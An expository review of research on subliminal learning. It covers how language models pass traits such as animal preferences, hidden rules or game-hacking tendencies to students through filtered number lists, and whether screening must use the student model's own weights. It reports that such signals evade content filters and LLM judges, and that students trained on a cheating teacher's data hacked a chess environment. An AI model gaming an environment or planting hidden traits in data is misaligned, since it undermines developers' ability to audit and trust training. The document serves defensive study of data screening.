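# Why screens for hidden trait signals in training data must be specific to the model being trained

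## Traits that pass through unrelated training data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model (the teacher) to another (the student) through training data that the teacher writes and that has no readable connection to the trait. In the best-known example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it did before. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026.

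Training on model-written text is now common. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, list several ways this happens: developers generate synthetic text at scale, refine models on their own outputs, fine-tune an open model on the answers of its chat-tuned sibling, and scrape web pages that other models wrote. These developers would like to know before training whether a dataset will pass on an unwanted trait. It is unclear whether a test for this can use the data alone or must also use the particular model being trained.

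### Models, training and distillation

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word, or a number). The base model is the set of weights from which an experimenter makes a teacher or a student, and in these experiments it is often a finished chat assistant. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, narrower dataset.

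Each training example has a gradient, which points in the direction of change to the model that would increase its error on that example. A training step moves the model the opposite way. Researchers usually compute the gradient for the weights, but they can also compute it for the activations, the internal numbers a model produces while processing text. Directions among the activations can correspond to traits. Adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can make a model talk like a pirate or favour cats without changing its weights.

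Distillation trains a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. With hard labels, the student trains on the teacher's text. With soft labels, it trains on the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position, which hold much more information. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* how much the choice of labels can matter. They gave a teacher a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on number lists the teacher wrote. With soft labels and about 90,000 lists, the students came to answer in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. With hard labels and a slightly different teacher, they needed 4.5 million lists, and the rate reached 17.0% at best.

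Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the weights and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for a weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $r$ is the rank (the narrow dimension they share), and $\alpha$ scales the change. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts 64,000.

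### The number-sequence experiment

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights. They made the teacher by prompting alone. They began its system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, with "You love cats. You think about cats all the time", and went on to ask the model to fill its answers with that love.

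The teacher then continues lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical request to the owl teacher. It begins "Take these numbers: 192, 437, 362, 144, 711" and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits each, as a comma-separated list with nothing else. The completion begins 654, 823, 571, 298, 436, which has no obvious connection to owls.

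The experimenters then discard every completion that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. Vo and colleagues report that this step removed between 23% and 38% of the number data in the original study. Cloud's team drew 10,000 examples from the remainder for each student. Blank and colleagues added a second filter, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to flag any list with a possible link to cats, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives, 18 for the hours it sleeps, or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII.

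The student starts as a fresh copy of the same Qwen model and is trained without the cat prompt. Blank and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter on 10,000 of the surviving lists, using hard labels, and then asked the student 50 questions, including "Name your favorite animal using only one word." The students named the cat in an average of 67.7% of their answers over six runs, compared with 2.0% for the untrained model. Results varied considerably between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 86%.

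A jump like this could come from training on numbers, regardless of which model generated them. Experimenters rule that out with control students, which train in the same way on data from a teacher without the trait. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game, then trained students on the teacher's number lists with soft labels. These students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students, whose numbers came from an unsteered model or from teachers with random steering vectors.

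The outcome also depends heavily on how the student trains. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats. The student named the cat in 3% of its answers after full fine-tuning and in 87% after training with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. When they tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning transferred it too. These results contradict the earlier conclusion by Nief and colleagues that LoRA itself caused the effect. Nief's team had seen the effect disappear under full fine-tuning and weaken at both very low and very high ranks, but they had used one learning rate for all ranks. Feng and colleagues advise auditors of synthetic data to consider how the data will be used. Even for a single fixed model, then, a dataset can be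 judged safe or unsafe only for a planned training run.

### The original result on different base models

Cloud and colleagues also varied the student's base model. According to Dubiński's team, which includes some of the original authors, the owl preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not when the base models differed, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Vo and colleagues describe the condition slightly more broadly, saying that the two models had to share a base or be "behaviorally matched".

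Several follow-ups also found little or no transfer between different models. Blank and colleagues ran the procedure in both directions between Qwen and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, another open chat model. Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo cat teacher named the cat in 1.2% of their answers, slightly less often than untrained Qwen. OLMo students trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher named the cat in 1.7% of their answers, compared with 1.5% before training.

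Dubiński and colleagues found that a trait can fail to pass to a model with a different base even when that model is able to learn it. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in strings of words and had it answer ordinary, unrelated instructions. A Qwen student trained on those answers improved its own letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, while its control student stayed at 26.6%. They then trained Nemotron-3-Nano, which has a different base, on data from a Qwen teacher. It scored 9.5%, and its control student scored 9.3%. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the skill but did not learn it from the Qwen teacher's data.

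The original study included a theoretical result as well as experiments. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it as showing that a single, sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the data are about. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, adds that the step may instead be at right angles to the teacher's direction, and that the theorem does not establish how much of the trait will pass to the student.

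### Filters, screens and checks on the finished model

A developer can look for an unwanted trait at three points. One is the data, where a content filter removes examples because of what they contain. The numbers-only rule and the search for cat-related numbers are both content filters. Such filters have a poor record of stopping traits from passing. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases of ordinary sentences instead of numbers, and two of five traits passed strongly despite aggressive filtering.

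In Madl's usage, a screen is any quantity computed before the student trains and used to predict whether the trait will transfer. It need not explain what the data mean or identify the examples that cause the transfer. A model-specific screen uses the student's own weights, gradients or activations.

The last chance to detect a trait is to check the finished model, after the developer has already paid for the training run. The favourite-animal questions are one such check, but they help only someone who already suspects an animal, and Egan and colleagues argue that the real danger is a trait nobody thought to test for. Questions can also miss a trait that is there. Vo and colleagues passed an owl preference down chains of ten students, each trained on number lists from the one before. The last students mentioned owls in 21.1% of their answers under Qwen's default system prompt. Without that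 prompt they never mentioned owls, although their activations still shifted in the owl direction on every test question. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, examine the weights instead. Their method translates a student's LoRA update into the words it favours, and it identified the trait of nearly every student they trained.

### The argument for consulting the student

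The result on different base models suggests that a screen has to be model-specific. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Transfer needs a shared starting point, meaning that teacher and student begin from the same weights.
2. The signal in the data is therefore non-semantic: a pattern that changes a model's traits although nothing in the data's meaning refers to them, and that acts only relative to those weights.
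3. A reader without those weights, whether a person, a classifier or another language model, cannot see the signal.
4. So a screen must use the student's own gradients or activations.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 qualify every one of these, and the reasoning has some loose joints even before the experiments come in.

The first premise generalises from experiments in which traits failed to transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe how the theorem and the negative results together suggested that a shared start "may be necessary". The theorem alone cannot establish that, because it covers only students that share the teacher's starting weights. The claim that transfer "needs" a shared start therefore rests on the pairs of models that experimenters happened to try, and later work has reported some transfer between different models.

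Since the effect appears mainly under a shared start, Blank and colleagues infer the second premise, that the teacher's outputs contain "non-semantic, model-specific traces" from which the student can reconstruct the teacher's bias. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why the traces should be specific. Some structure inside the teacher turns a liking for owls into a slight shift in which numbers it outputs, and a student can work back from the shift to the liking only if it has the same structure. According to the paper, however, a shared start is required if such structures do not arise on their own when two networks train on similar data. If they do arise, the first two premises are both weaker.

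The third premise makes the largest inference, from what a pattern does to who can detect it. A pattern might affect only one model and still look unusual to others. Someone comparing a cat teacher's lists with ordinary lists could notice that certain numbers appear too often without knowing how they would affect a student. In support of the premise, Blank and colleagues' judge model was told which animal to look for and still passed the lists that took students to 67.7%. But one judge with one set of instructions is weak evidence that other models cannot detect the pattern.

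The other three premises don't establish the fourth. Even if only the right weights reveal the signal, a second model made from the same weights might work as well as the student, and perhaps a closely related model would too. Having the right weights also doesn't guarantee that anything computed from them will predict the outcome. The most direct candidate is Madl's coverage, the cosine between the student's first training update and the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it gained the trait. A value near 1 means that the student's first update points in nearly the same direction as the teacher's change. Computing coverage requires the student's weights and the teacher's weights from before and after the teacher gained the trait, but a developer who buys data from a company with a closed model has only the student's.

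## Why the same data can affect one model and not another

The second premise is that the pattern in a teacher's data has an effect only relative to one set of weights. Its mathematical basis is the theorem in the original study. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) rederives that theorem in a few lines for networks that learn to match a teacher's numerical outputs.

### The first training step

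Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$, and training then gives the teacher its trait by changing its weights by $D$. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be a table with one row per output of the model and one column per weight, where each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. If $D$ is small, the teacher's outputs on $x$ differ from the original model's by about $J(x)D$.

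The student is still at $\theta_0$, so $J(x)D$ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. If it trains to reduce half the squared gap, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta = \eta\, E\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\, D$$

where $E$ is the average over the training inputs. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. $J$ converts the teacher's change in weights into a change in outputs, which is all that the training data contain, and $J^\top$ converts that change in outputs back into a change in weights. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

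$$D \cdot \Delta = \eta\, E\big[\,|J(x)D|^2\,\big]$$

An average of squares cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's outputs did not change, to first order, on any training input. Otherwise, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. The inputs can be number lists or images of random noise, because the algebra does not depend on their meaning.

The result also holds for language models, which produce probabilities and train on a different loss. Madl gives the general form, which has an extra matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$. For next-token probabilities $p$, this matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which also cannot make the overlap negative. Training on text sampled from the teacher, instead of on its probabilities, gives the same step on average, plus sampling noise.

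A student with different starting weights has a different sensitivity, $J'(x)$, and a different gap, $g(x)$, so its first step is $\eta\,E[J'(x)^\top g(x)]$. The gap now includes every difference between the two models from before the teacher had the trait, and $J'$ converts it into weight changes by a rule unrelated to the teacher's. The step's overlap with $D$ can therefore be positive or negative. If the two models have different architectures, $D$ is not a direction in the student's weights. The theorem gives no reason to expect transfer in these cases.

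### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, and the step size is 0.5. The teacher's weights have moved by $D = (0.3, 0.1)$. The output's sensitivity to the weights at the shared starting point is $J = (1, 1)$, so raising either weight raises the output by the same amount. The teacher's output has therefore risen by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

Student A shares the teacher's starting weights. Its step is 0.5 × 0.4 × (1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2), and the step's overlap with $D$ is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08. Student B starts from different weights. It happens to have the same gap of 0.4, but its sensitivity is (1, −1), so its step is (0.2, −0.2). Suppose that in both students the strength of the trait depends only on the second weight, which corresponds to the direction (0, 1).

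| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | the teacher's | different |
| Sensitivity | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Output gap before the step | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First step | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| Output gap after the step | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the trait | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Both students now match the teacher's output perfectly, so you could not tell from their fit to the data alone that A had gained the trait and B had lost some of it.

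The guarantee for student A is also limited, because it applies to $D$ as a whole and not to the trait. If the teacher instead moves by $D = (0.3, -0.1)$ and the trait grows as the second weight falls, the teacher gains 0.1 of the trait. The gap is 0.2, and student A's step is (0.1, 0.1). The overlap is still positive at 0.02, but A loses 0.1 of the trait because its second weight rises. A shared start guarantees movement toward the trait only if $D$ points in the trait's direction, as it would after a single small training step on the trait alone.

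### From one step to a whole training run

Real students train for hundreds or thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as valid only near the shared starting point. As the teacher moves further from that point, its outputs become more distinctive and the student's signal becomes clearer, but the student can also fit those outputs while accumulating changes unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

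The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while most of the language-model experiments use Adam, which scales each weight's update separately. In the last example, multiplying the second weight's update by four changes the step to (0.1, 0.4) and the overlap to −0.01. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the alignment lasts.

Most of those experiments use a small network from the original study that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns the digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The experimenters then test the student on digits, which it never trained on.

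Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this 100 times with three extra outputs. The students classified 55.3% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, and single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Throughout training, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient the student was following with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but only barely. Their average cosine was 0.0075, which means they were nearly at right angles.

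That slight agreement was enough to transfer digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed from each gradient the part that pointed toward better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. They had trained the students with Adam, which had not destroyed the alignment. A gentler remedy, which penalises the student early in training for departing from the original model's outputs, left accuracy at 49.0%. Removing part of the gradient was successful, but it requires knowing the trait in advance.

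Brockers and colleagues tested which shared weights matter by giving parts of the student new random weights before training, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Students with new hidden layers did worse but still learned to classify digits if there were enough extra outputs. Students with a different architecture could also learn, including those with one layer more or fewer than the teacher and a convolutional network. Replacing the weights in the layer that produces the extra outputs nearly stopped transfer, and replacing those in the layer that produces the digit outputs reduced accuracy to chance.

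Their explanation is that the extra outputs are fixed random readings of the teacher's internal representation. A student that takes the same readings can rebuild part of that representation from scratch, and the teacher's digit layer can decode it if the student has that layer too. A partial mismatch in the layer for the extra outputs does partial damage. If $r$ is the size of the mismatch relative to the layer's weights, their theory limits the alignment between teacher and student to $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of its original value, so a mismatch as large as the weights would leave at most 71%. The bound fitted the first hidden layer well, but alignment in the second fell faster than the bound predicts.

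Brockers and colleagues also found that transfer can fail when the student begins as an exact copy. When they made the internal representation very wide, transfer collapsed, mainly because the layer for the extra outputs drifted during training. In these networks, a full shared start is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer, and it is mostly the output layers that have to match. A language model uses one vocabulary layer for both the numbers and the animal names. Brockers and colleagues expect their account to extend to that case but have not tested it.

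Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested the first-order approximation in language models. They scored each number list by its log probability under the trait prompt minus its average log probability under neutral prompts. Lists from a teacher with the trait must score above zero on average, though any single list may not. They then trained Qwen and Llama models for one step on each of 1,000 lists and measured how far the step moved the model toward the trait. The first-order calculation predicted these movements closely, but the scores correlated with them only weakly, at between 0.05 and 0.27.

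Over 200 steps the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Some of that rise comes from averaging, because the later figure compares ten whole datasets, and the noise of individual lists cancels within each one. Still, the rise agrees with the digit experiments in that each step pushes the model very weakly and the pushes add up because they share a direction. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. With the training set fixed at 60,000 rows, transfer grew with the number of distinct lists, so new lists were more effective than many repeats of a few.

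### The student learns the teacher's steering vector

This algebra assumes that the teacher's weights changed. In most of the language-model experiments they did not, since the teacher is the original model with a cat-loving prompt, so $D$ is zero. Blank and colleagues help to explain these cases by arguing that the prompt acts on the model much as a steering vector does. A vector added to the activations can replace $D$ in the algebra. If $J$ now stands for the sensitivity of the outputs to the activations, the same calculation gives a gradient step that overlaps with the vector. Blank and colleagues present their own version of this explanation as preliminary.

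The researchers found the teacher's vector by running the model on number prompts, under the cat prompt and under a neutral one, and averaging the difference in activations. They measured the student's shift by comparing the activations of the trained and untrained models, both under the neutral prompt. This shift aligned increasingly with the teacher's vector over the first 1,000 training steps. In control students, trained on numbers generated under the neutral prompt, the cosine similarity between the shift and the teacher's vector stayed near 0.1.

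The similarity between the teacher's and student's vectors could be a side effect, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both. When they removed the teacher's vector while the prompted teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on those numbers gained almost none of the preference for cats. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, students gained the preference. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model also made it favour cats, and undoing the trained student's shift in that direction removed more than half of its preference.

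The vector also accounts for part of the cat prompt's effect on the numbers. Adding it to the unprompted model reduced the loss on the cat teacher's lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about 32% of the reduction from the full cat prompt. The results held when the teacher wrote code or paraphrases instead of numbers. They also held, at lower rates, for a teacher fine-tuned to have the preference on 400 questions and answers. That teacher's students named the cat in 19.2% of answers after nine passes over the data.

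This may explain how training on numbers can give a model a liking for cats. A cat vector has effects that follow from its meaning, such as more talk of cats, and accidental effects, such as a slight preference for some numbers over others. Filtering the data removes the first kind but not the second. A student made from the same model can reproduce the accidental effects by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. Blank and colleagues support this with random vectors, which have no meaning. Students trained on numbers from a teacher steered with a random vector learned that vector too, though what they said did not recognisably change.

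If that is right, a trait should transfer only if its vector can produce the trait. Across 16 animals in Qwen, students tended to acquire a preference more strongly when its vector steered the untrained model well (correlation 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering had no effect and nothing transferred. Tang and colleagues found the same association in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, but could no longer detect it once they accounted for how strongly each teacher held its preference. The strength of the teacher's preference is easier to measure and may be the real predictor, at least in small models.

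Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent, including under full fine-tuning, by using a much higher learning rate. Blank and colleagues had also concluded that the effect in language models needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. With plain gradient descent, a small share of their LoRA weights had such large gradients that they obscured the signal. The Pythia result suggests that this failure was a matter of tuning.

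The vector also explains only part of the student's preference. Adding it to an untrained Qwen does not reproduce the whole preference, and removing it from the student leaves some of the preference in place. The steering-vector explanation fails entirely for the digit networks. When Blank and colleagues let student networks adjust only the constants added at each layer, which is equivalent to learning a steering vector, accuracy stayed near 10%.

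### One model's vector on another model's numbers

If the numbers reflect accidental effects of one model's cat vector, another model's cat vector should not help predict them. Blank and colleagues tested this without training any students. They extracted vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) from both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Then they steered each model with its own vector for the trait behind a set of numbers and measured how much the model's loss on those numbers changed.

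Each model's vectors reliably reduced its loss on numbers it had written itself, but OLMo's vectors increased its loss on Qwen's numbers. The test is informative because both models had a usable vector for the trait, and the vectors differed in how they affected the choice of numbers.

In a repeat of the test on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two siblings from one model family, steering reduced the loss for every combination of model and data. Steering the Instruct model reduced its loss on ordinary text by 61.3% when the text was its own and by 57.3% when it was its sibling's. The reduction on the sibling's numbers was smaller. Further training had evidently not erased the accidental links between traits and numbers. However, the test did not include training one sibling on the other's numbers, so the lower loss does not show that traits transfer between them.

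Qwen2.5 comes in several sizes, each with its own pretraining run. The team took numbers from the seven-billion-parameter cat teacher and trained models of four other sizes on them. Sharing a developer and family name with the teacher was not enough to transfer the trait. The largest gain over the same model before this training was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 65.7 points for a student of the teacher's own size.

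The training runs between Qwen and OLMo are a little harder to interpret than the reported failure suggests. Blank and colleagues tested dogs and tigers as well as cats. Qwen students trained on the OLMo tiger teacher's numbers named the tiger in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4% before training. OLMo students trained on the Qwen dog teacher's numbers named the dog in 13.2%, up from 11.9%. Because these comparisons are with untrained models rather than control students, they could miss a small transfer for tigers if training on any numbers lowers the rate.

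Liu and colleagues exchanged number lists among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. For each student, they chose the 10,000 lists, out of 40,000, that scored highest for the trait by the student's own probabilities. Even with this selection, owl preference stayed at or below about 2% in every pair of different models, compared with 6.8% to 29.3% in students trained on their own model's lists.

The students had learned the lists, predicting the next token correctly at least 96% of the time. In a closer look at 100 updates, their weights had also moved about as far as those of same-model students. But all three same-model students had moved toward the owl trait, while five of the six others had moved away from it. As in the smaller worked example, the students fit the data well but moved in a different direction. The initial scores did not predict this difference, since the chosen lists scored higher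 for owls than the same-model lists in five of the six pairs.

### Noise added to the shared weights

The links between traits and numbers might still have a meaning that nobody has spotted. For instance, a cat-loving model could write more nines because of a cat's nine lives. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe tried to test this by adding random noise to the model's weights. If the links come from meaningful associations that the model learned in training, the noise should obscure them and weaken transfer. If they are accidents of the weights, the noise should create more of them and strengthen transfer.

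Researchers added random noise to the weight matrices of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but had to leave Llama's attention weights unchanged. The spread of the noise was 10% of each matrix's spread in Gemma and 15% in Llama. The noised copy then served as both teacher and student. Over ten random draws of the noise, the shift in animal preference was 1.9 times as large as without noise in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The increase may have been smaller in Llama because its students with prompted teachers already named the target animal nearly every time, which left little room for a larger shift. Before training, the noise barely changed the models' preferences.

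The result favours accidental links, but Hadley and Gultepe left out an important control: giving teacher and student different noise. Different noise should help much less, or even hurt, if shared accidents carry the trait, but it should work about as well as shared noise if noise simply makes a model easier to sway. They acknowledge that they ran only one version of the test, and that it shows the effect is sensitive to noise but not that noise drives it in ordinary models.

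They also suggest treating the teacher as a nearly random map from prompts to datasets, in which a tiger prompt and a lion prompt need not produce similar numbers. This is hard to reconcile with a result from Dong and colleagues. When trained on few number lists, students of a tiger teacher often came to prefer lions, and students of a dolphin teacher preferred whales. Students usually came to prefer the intended animal only when trained on more data. A student that recovers the signal imperfectly seems to learn a preference close in meaning to the teacher's, which would be surprising if the mapping from trait to numbers and back were nearly random.

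### Divergence tokens

The signal is spread unevenly through the data. Simon Schrodi and colleagues introduced the term "divergence token" for a position at which teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers cats and one that prefers owls might continue a list with the same numbers except at one position, where the first would write 61 and the second 64. As Amjith and colleagues describe the result, leaving these positions out of the training loss removes most of the trait transfer. Brockers and colleagues put divergence tokens at around 5% of all tokens.

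The derivation helps explain this. If the trait doesn't change the teacher's probabilities at a position, $J(x)D$ is zero there and the position adds nothing to the student's movement. A slight change in probabilities can change the most likely token only where two candidates were almost tied, and which ones are depends on the model.

Where divergence tokens fall also depends on the trait. *Imprinting* (2026) compared two teachers made from Qwen3-32B, one inclined to accept harm and one to avoid it. About 2% of positions in their answers were divergence tokens. For the harm-avoiding teacher, these fell disproportionately on function words, such as articles and prepositions, while for the harm-accepting teacher the rate was highest on content words. Among words common in both sets of answers, 941 diverged at significantly different rates for the two teachers, and as a group these words were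 not obviously about safety or danger. A list of suspicious words made for one teacher would therefore be of little use for another.

Identifying divergence tokens requires running the teacher and at least one alternative version of it on the same text. A buyer who has only the finished dataset cannot do that.

Amir Zur and colleagues proposed earlier that the signal lies in pairs of tokens that the model's output layer happens to link, such as "owl" and "087", so that training on one raises the probability of the other. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi's team found that transfer persisted when they excluded such tokens from training. Blank's team add that a simple link between tokens would make students answer any question about animals with "cat", but students never say "cat" when asked for their least favourite animal.

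### Does a prompted teacher reduce to one vector?

Hadley and Gultepe dispute the claim that prompted teachers pass on a steering vector. They compared students of prompted teachers with students of steered teachers, using the same animals. When the teacher was steered, the change that training made to the student's activations closely matched the teacher's vector, and the match peaked sharply at the layer where they had applied the vector. When they translated the change into words, they got "cats" or "owl". When the teacher was prompted, there was no such peak and the change translated into unrelated words, even though the student acquired the preference for the animal at least as well.

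Prompted students may learn a vector that does not resemble the reference. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained only a single vector on the number lists. This transferred the preference even more strongly than LoRA did when the lists came from steered teachers, but produced no reliable transfer when they came from prompted teachers.

The two teams measured different things, which may explain some of the conflict. Blank and colleagues took their reference vector from the effect of the cat prompt on number prompts, while Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", compared with the average for 55 animals. A student could match one vector without matching the other. The teams' models also differed. Both teams used Llama 3.1 8B, but on that model Blank's team ran their interventions on paraphrases rather than numbers.

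None of this explains why a freely trained vector failed. A more likely reason is the choice of layers where the vector is added. Hadley and Gultepe trained theirs at one fixed layer. In Qwen, Blank and colleagues extracted the student's vector at layer 10 but added it at every layer, a larger intervention than "a single steering vector" suggests.

Position in the text may matter too. Nief and colleagues switched a trained Qwen student's LoRA adapter on and off at individual tokens. Most of the animal preference remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere except there. The effect came mostly from early layers. If a student learns to shift its activations at one word, early in the network, a constant vector at a later layer would have trouble imitating it, and the student's average shift over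 a whole answer might not resemble any recognizable trait. Training a vector on a prompted teacher's numbers, at that word and in those early layers, would test this. If it worked, both sets of results could be correct. If it failed, a search for one trait direction in the activations could miss traits that came from a prompt.

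## How far transfer depends on a shared starting point

The first premise is that a trait passes from teacher to student only when both start from the same weights. Most of the evidence for it comes from pairs of models that are either identical or different in almost every way. Qwen and OLMo, for example, have different developers, training data and vocabularies, so a failure to transfer between them does not show which difference prevented it. Tang and colleagues instead compared models that differ in one respect at a time and found some transfer in every kind of pair they tried.

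### Pairs that differ in one respect

A language model starts with random weights and is pretrained on a large collection of text in some order. Tang and colleagues paired models that shared the same starting weights, the same text order, both or neither. Most were versions of Pythia-160M, an open research model with 160 million weights. The team also used OLMo models with about a billion weights, each pretrained on one of three text collections.

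The shared starting point in the first premise is the finished weights from which an experimenter makes both teacher and student, not these random weights. Two Pythia models that begin with the same random weights but are trained on their text in a different order finish with different weights, so under the premise no trait should pass between them.

Three released versions of Pythia were supposed to differ from the original only in their random starting weights. In the saved copies, however, the original's starting weights had replaced the new ones by the first training step, so the team trained two new versions. They also reran the original recipe, with the same starting weights and order of text, on eight graphics processors instead of 32. Traits passed between the original and this rerun only about as well as between versions that had seen their text in different orders. Repeating a recipe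 therefore does not seem to produce an equivalent model for trait transfer, probably because small numerical differences accumulated over the 143,000 training steps.

None of these models had chat training, so they continue text instead of answering questions. The team made each teacher by fine-tuning a model on 50 unfinished sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and each student trained on 10,000 filtered lists with hard labels. To measure the preference, the team gave the student 50 new unfinished sentences and recorded the probability it assigned to the animal's name as the next word. Control students trained with the same settings on numbers from the teacher's base model.

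Each pair of models produced several hundred students, because the team usually combined ten teachers with between 30 and 56 sets of student training settings. Many of these settings transferred little between different models, and an average would hide the few that worked. Tang and colleagues therefore counted "exceedances". An exceedance is a student that gives the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal. If $p_i$ is the probability for student $i$ of a biased teacher, and $c_j$ is the probability for control student $j$, the number of exceedances is

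$$E = \#\{\,i : p_i > \max_j c_j\,\}$$

Some students will beat every control by luck. To estimate how many, the team took each group of students with the same training settings, relabelled a random member as the control, and counted again. They repeated this 20,000 times.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain of those students (points) | Largest gain (points) |
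|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Random weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Order of text only | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Random weights only | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Text collection only | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and families** | | | |
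| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, far more students exceeded their controls than expected by chance. Among Pythia models with neither factor in common, 5,010 of 26,879 students did so, whereas random relabelling gave more than 586 only 5% of the time. In two sets of dog runs between different models, the effect was large enough to check whether the transfer was specific to dogs. The probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points, and no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1.

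An exceedance count can show that transfer happens, but it gives little information about the typical student. The table reports gains only for students that beat all their controls, so the median of 0.8 points describes the most successful fifth of students, and the maximum of 61.1 comes from a single run. That median also combines animals with very different results. Among the exceedances in that row, the median gain was 5.6 points for dogs and 0.4 for pigs. Averaged over all students, the preference for dogs rose about 45 points more in same-model pairs than in pairs with neither factor in common.

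Sharing initial random weights accounts for only a little of this advantage. In Pythia, it added about 7 points to the average dog preference, compared with sharing neither the initial weights nor the order of training text. Sharing only the order of text added nothing detectable. In OLMo, sharing initial weights made no detectable difference either. Sharing exactly the same finished weights helps most by far, as the first premise would suggest, although transfer does not require it.

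### Small models and long training

Most of the detailed results come from a model with 160 million weights, about a fortieth the size of the Qwen model in the cat experiments. Tang and colleagues warn that larger models, or models with chat training, may behave differently. The traits were also simple, mostly favourite animals, although favourite trees and colours passed between different models too.

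Training time also affects the comparison. In Pythia, transfer within the same model usually peaked after three to ten passes over the data and then declined, while average transfer between different models was still rising after twenty passes. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came from these long runs, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so someone training a useful model would normally stop earlier.

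Damage to the students cannot explain the whole effect. Control students deteriorated in a similar way without gaining the preference, and transfer between models was already detectable in much shorter runs. The OLMo students hardly deteriorated. The Pythia results are therefore good evidence that transfer between different models exists, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how large it would be in practice.

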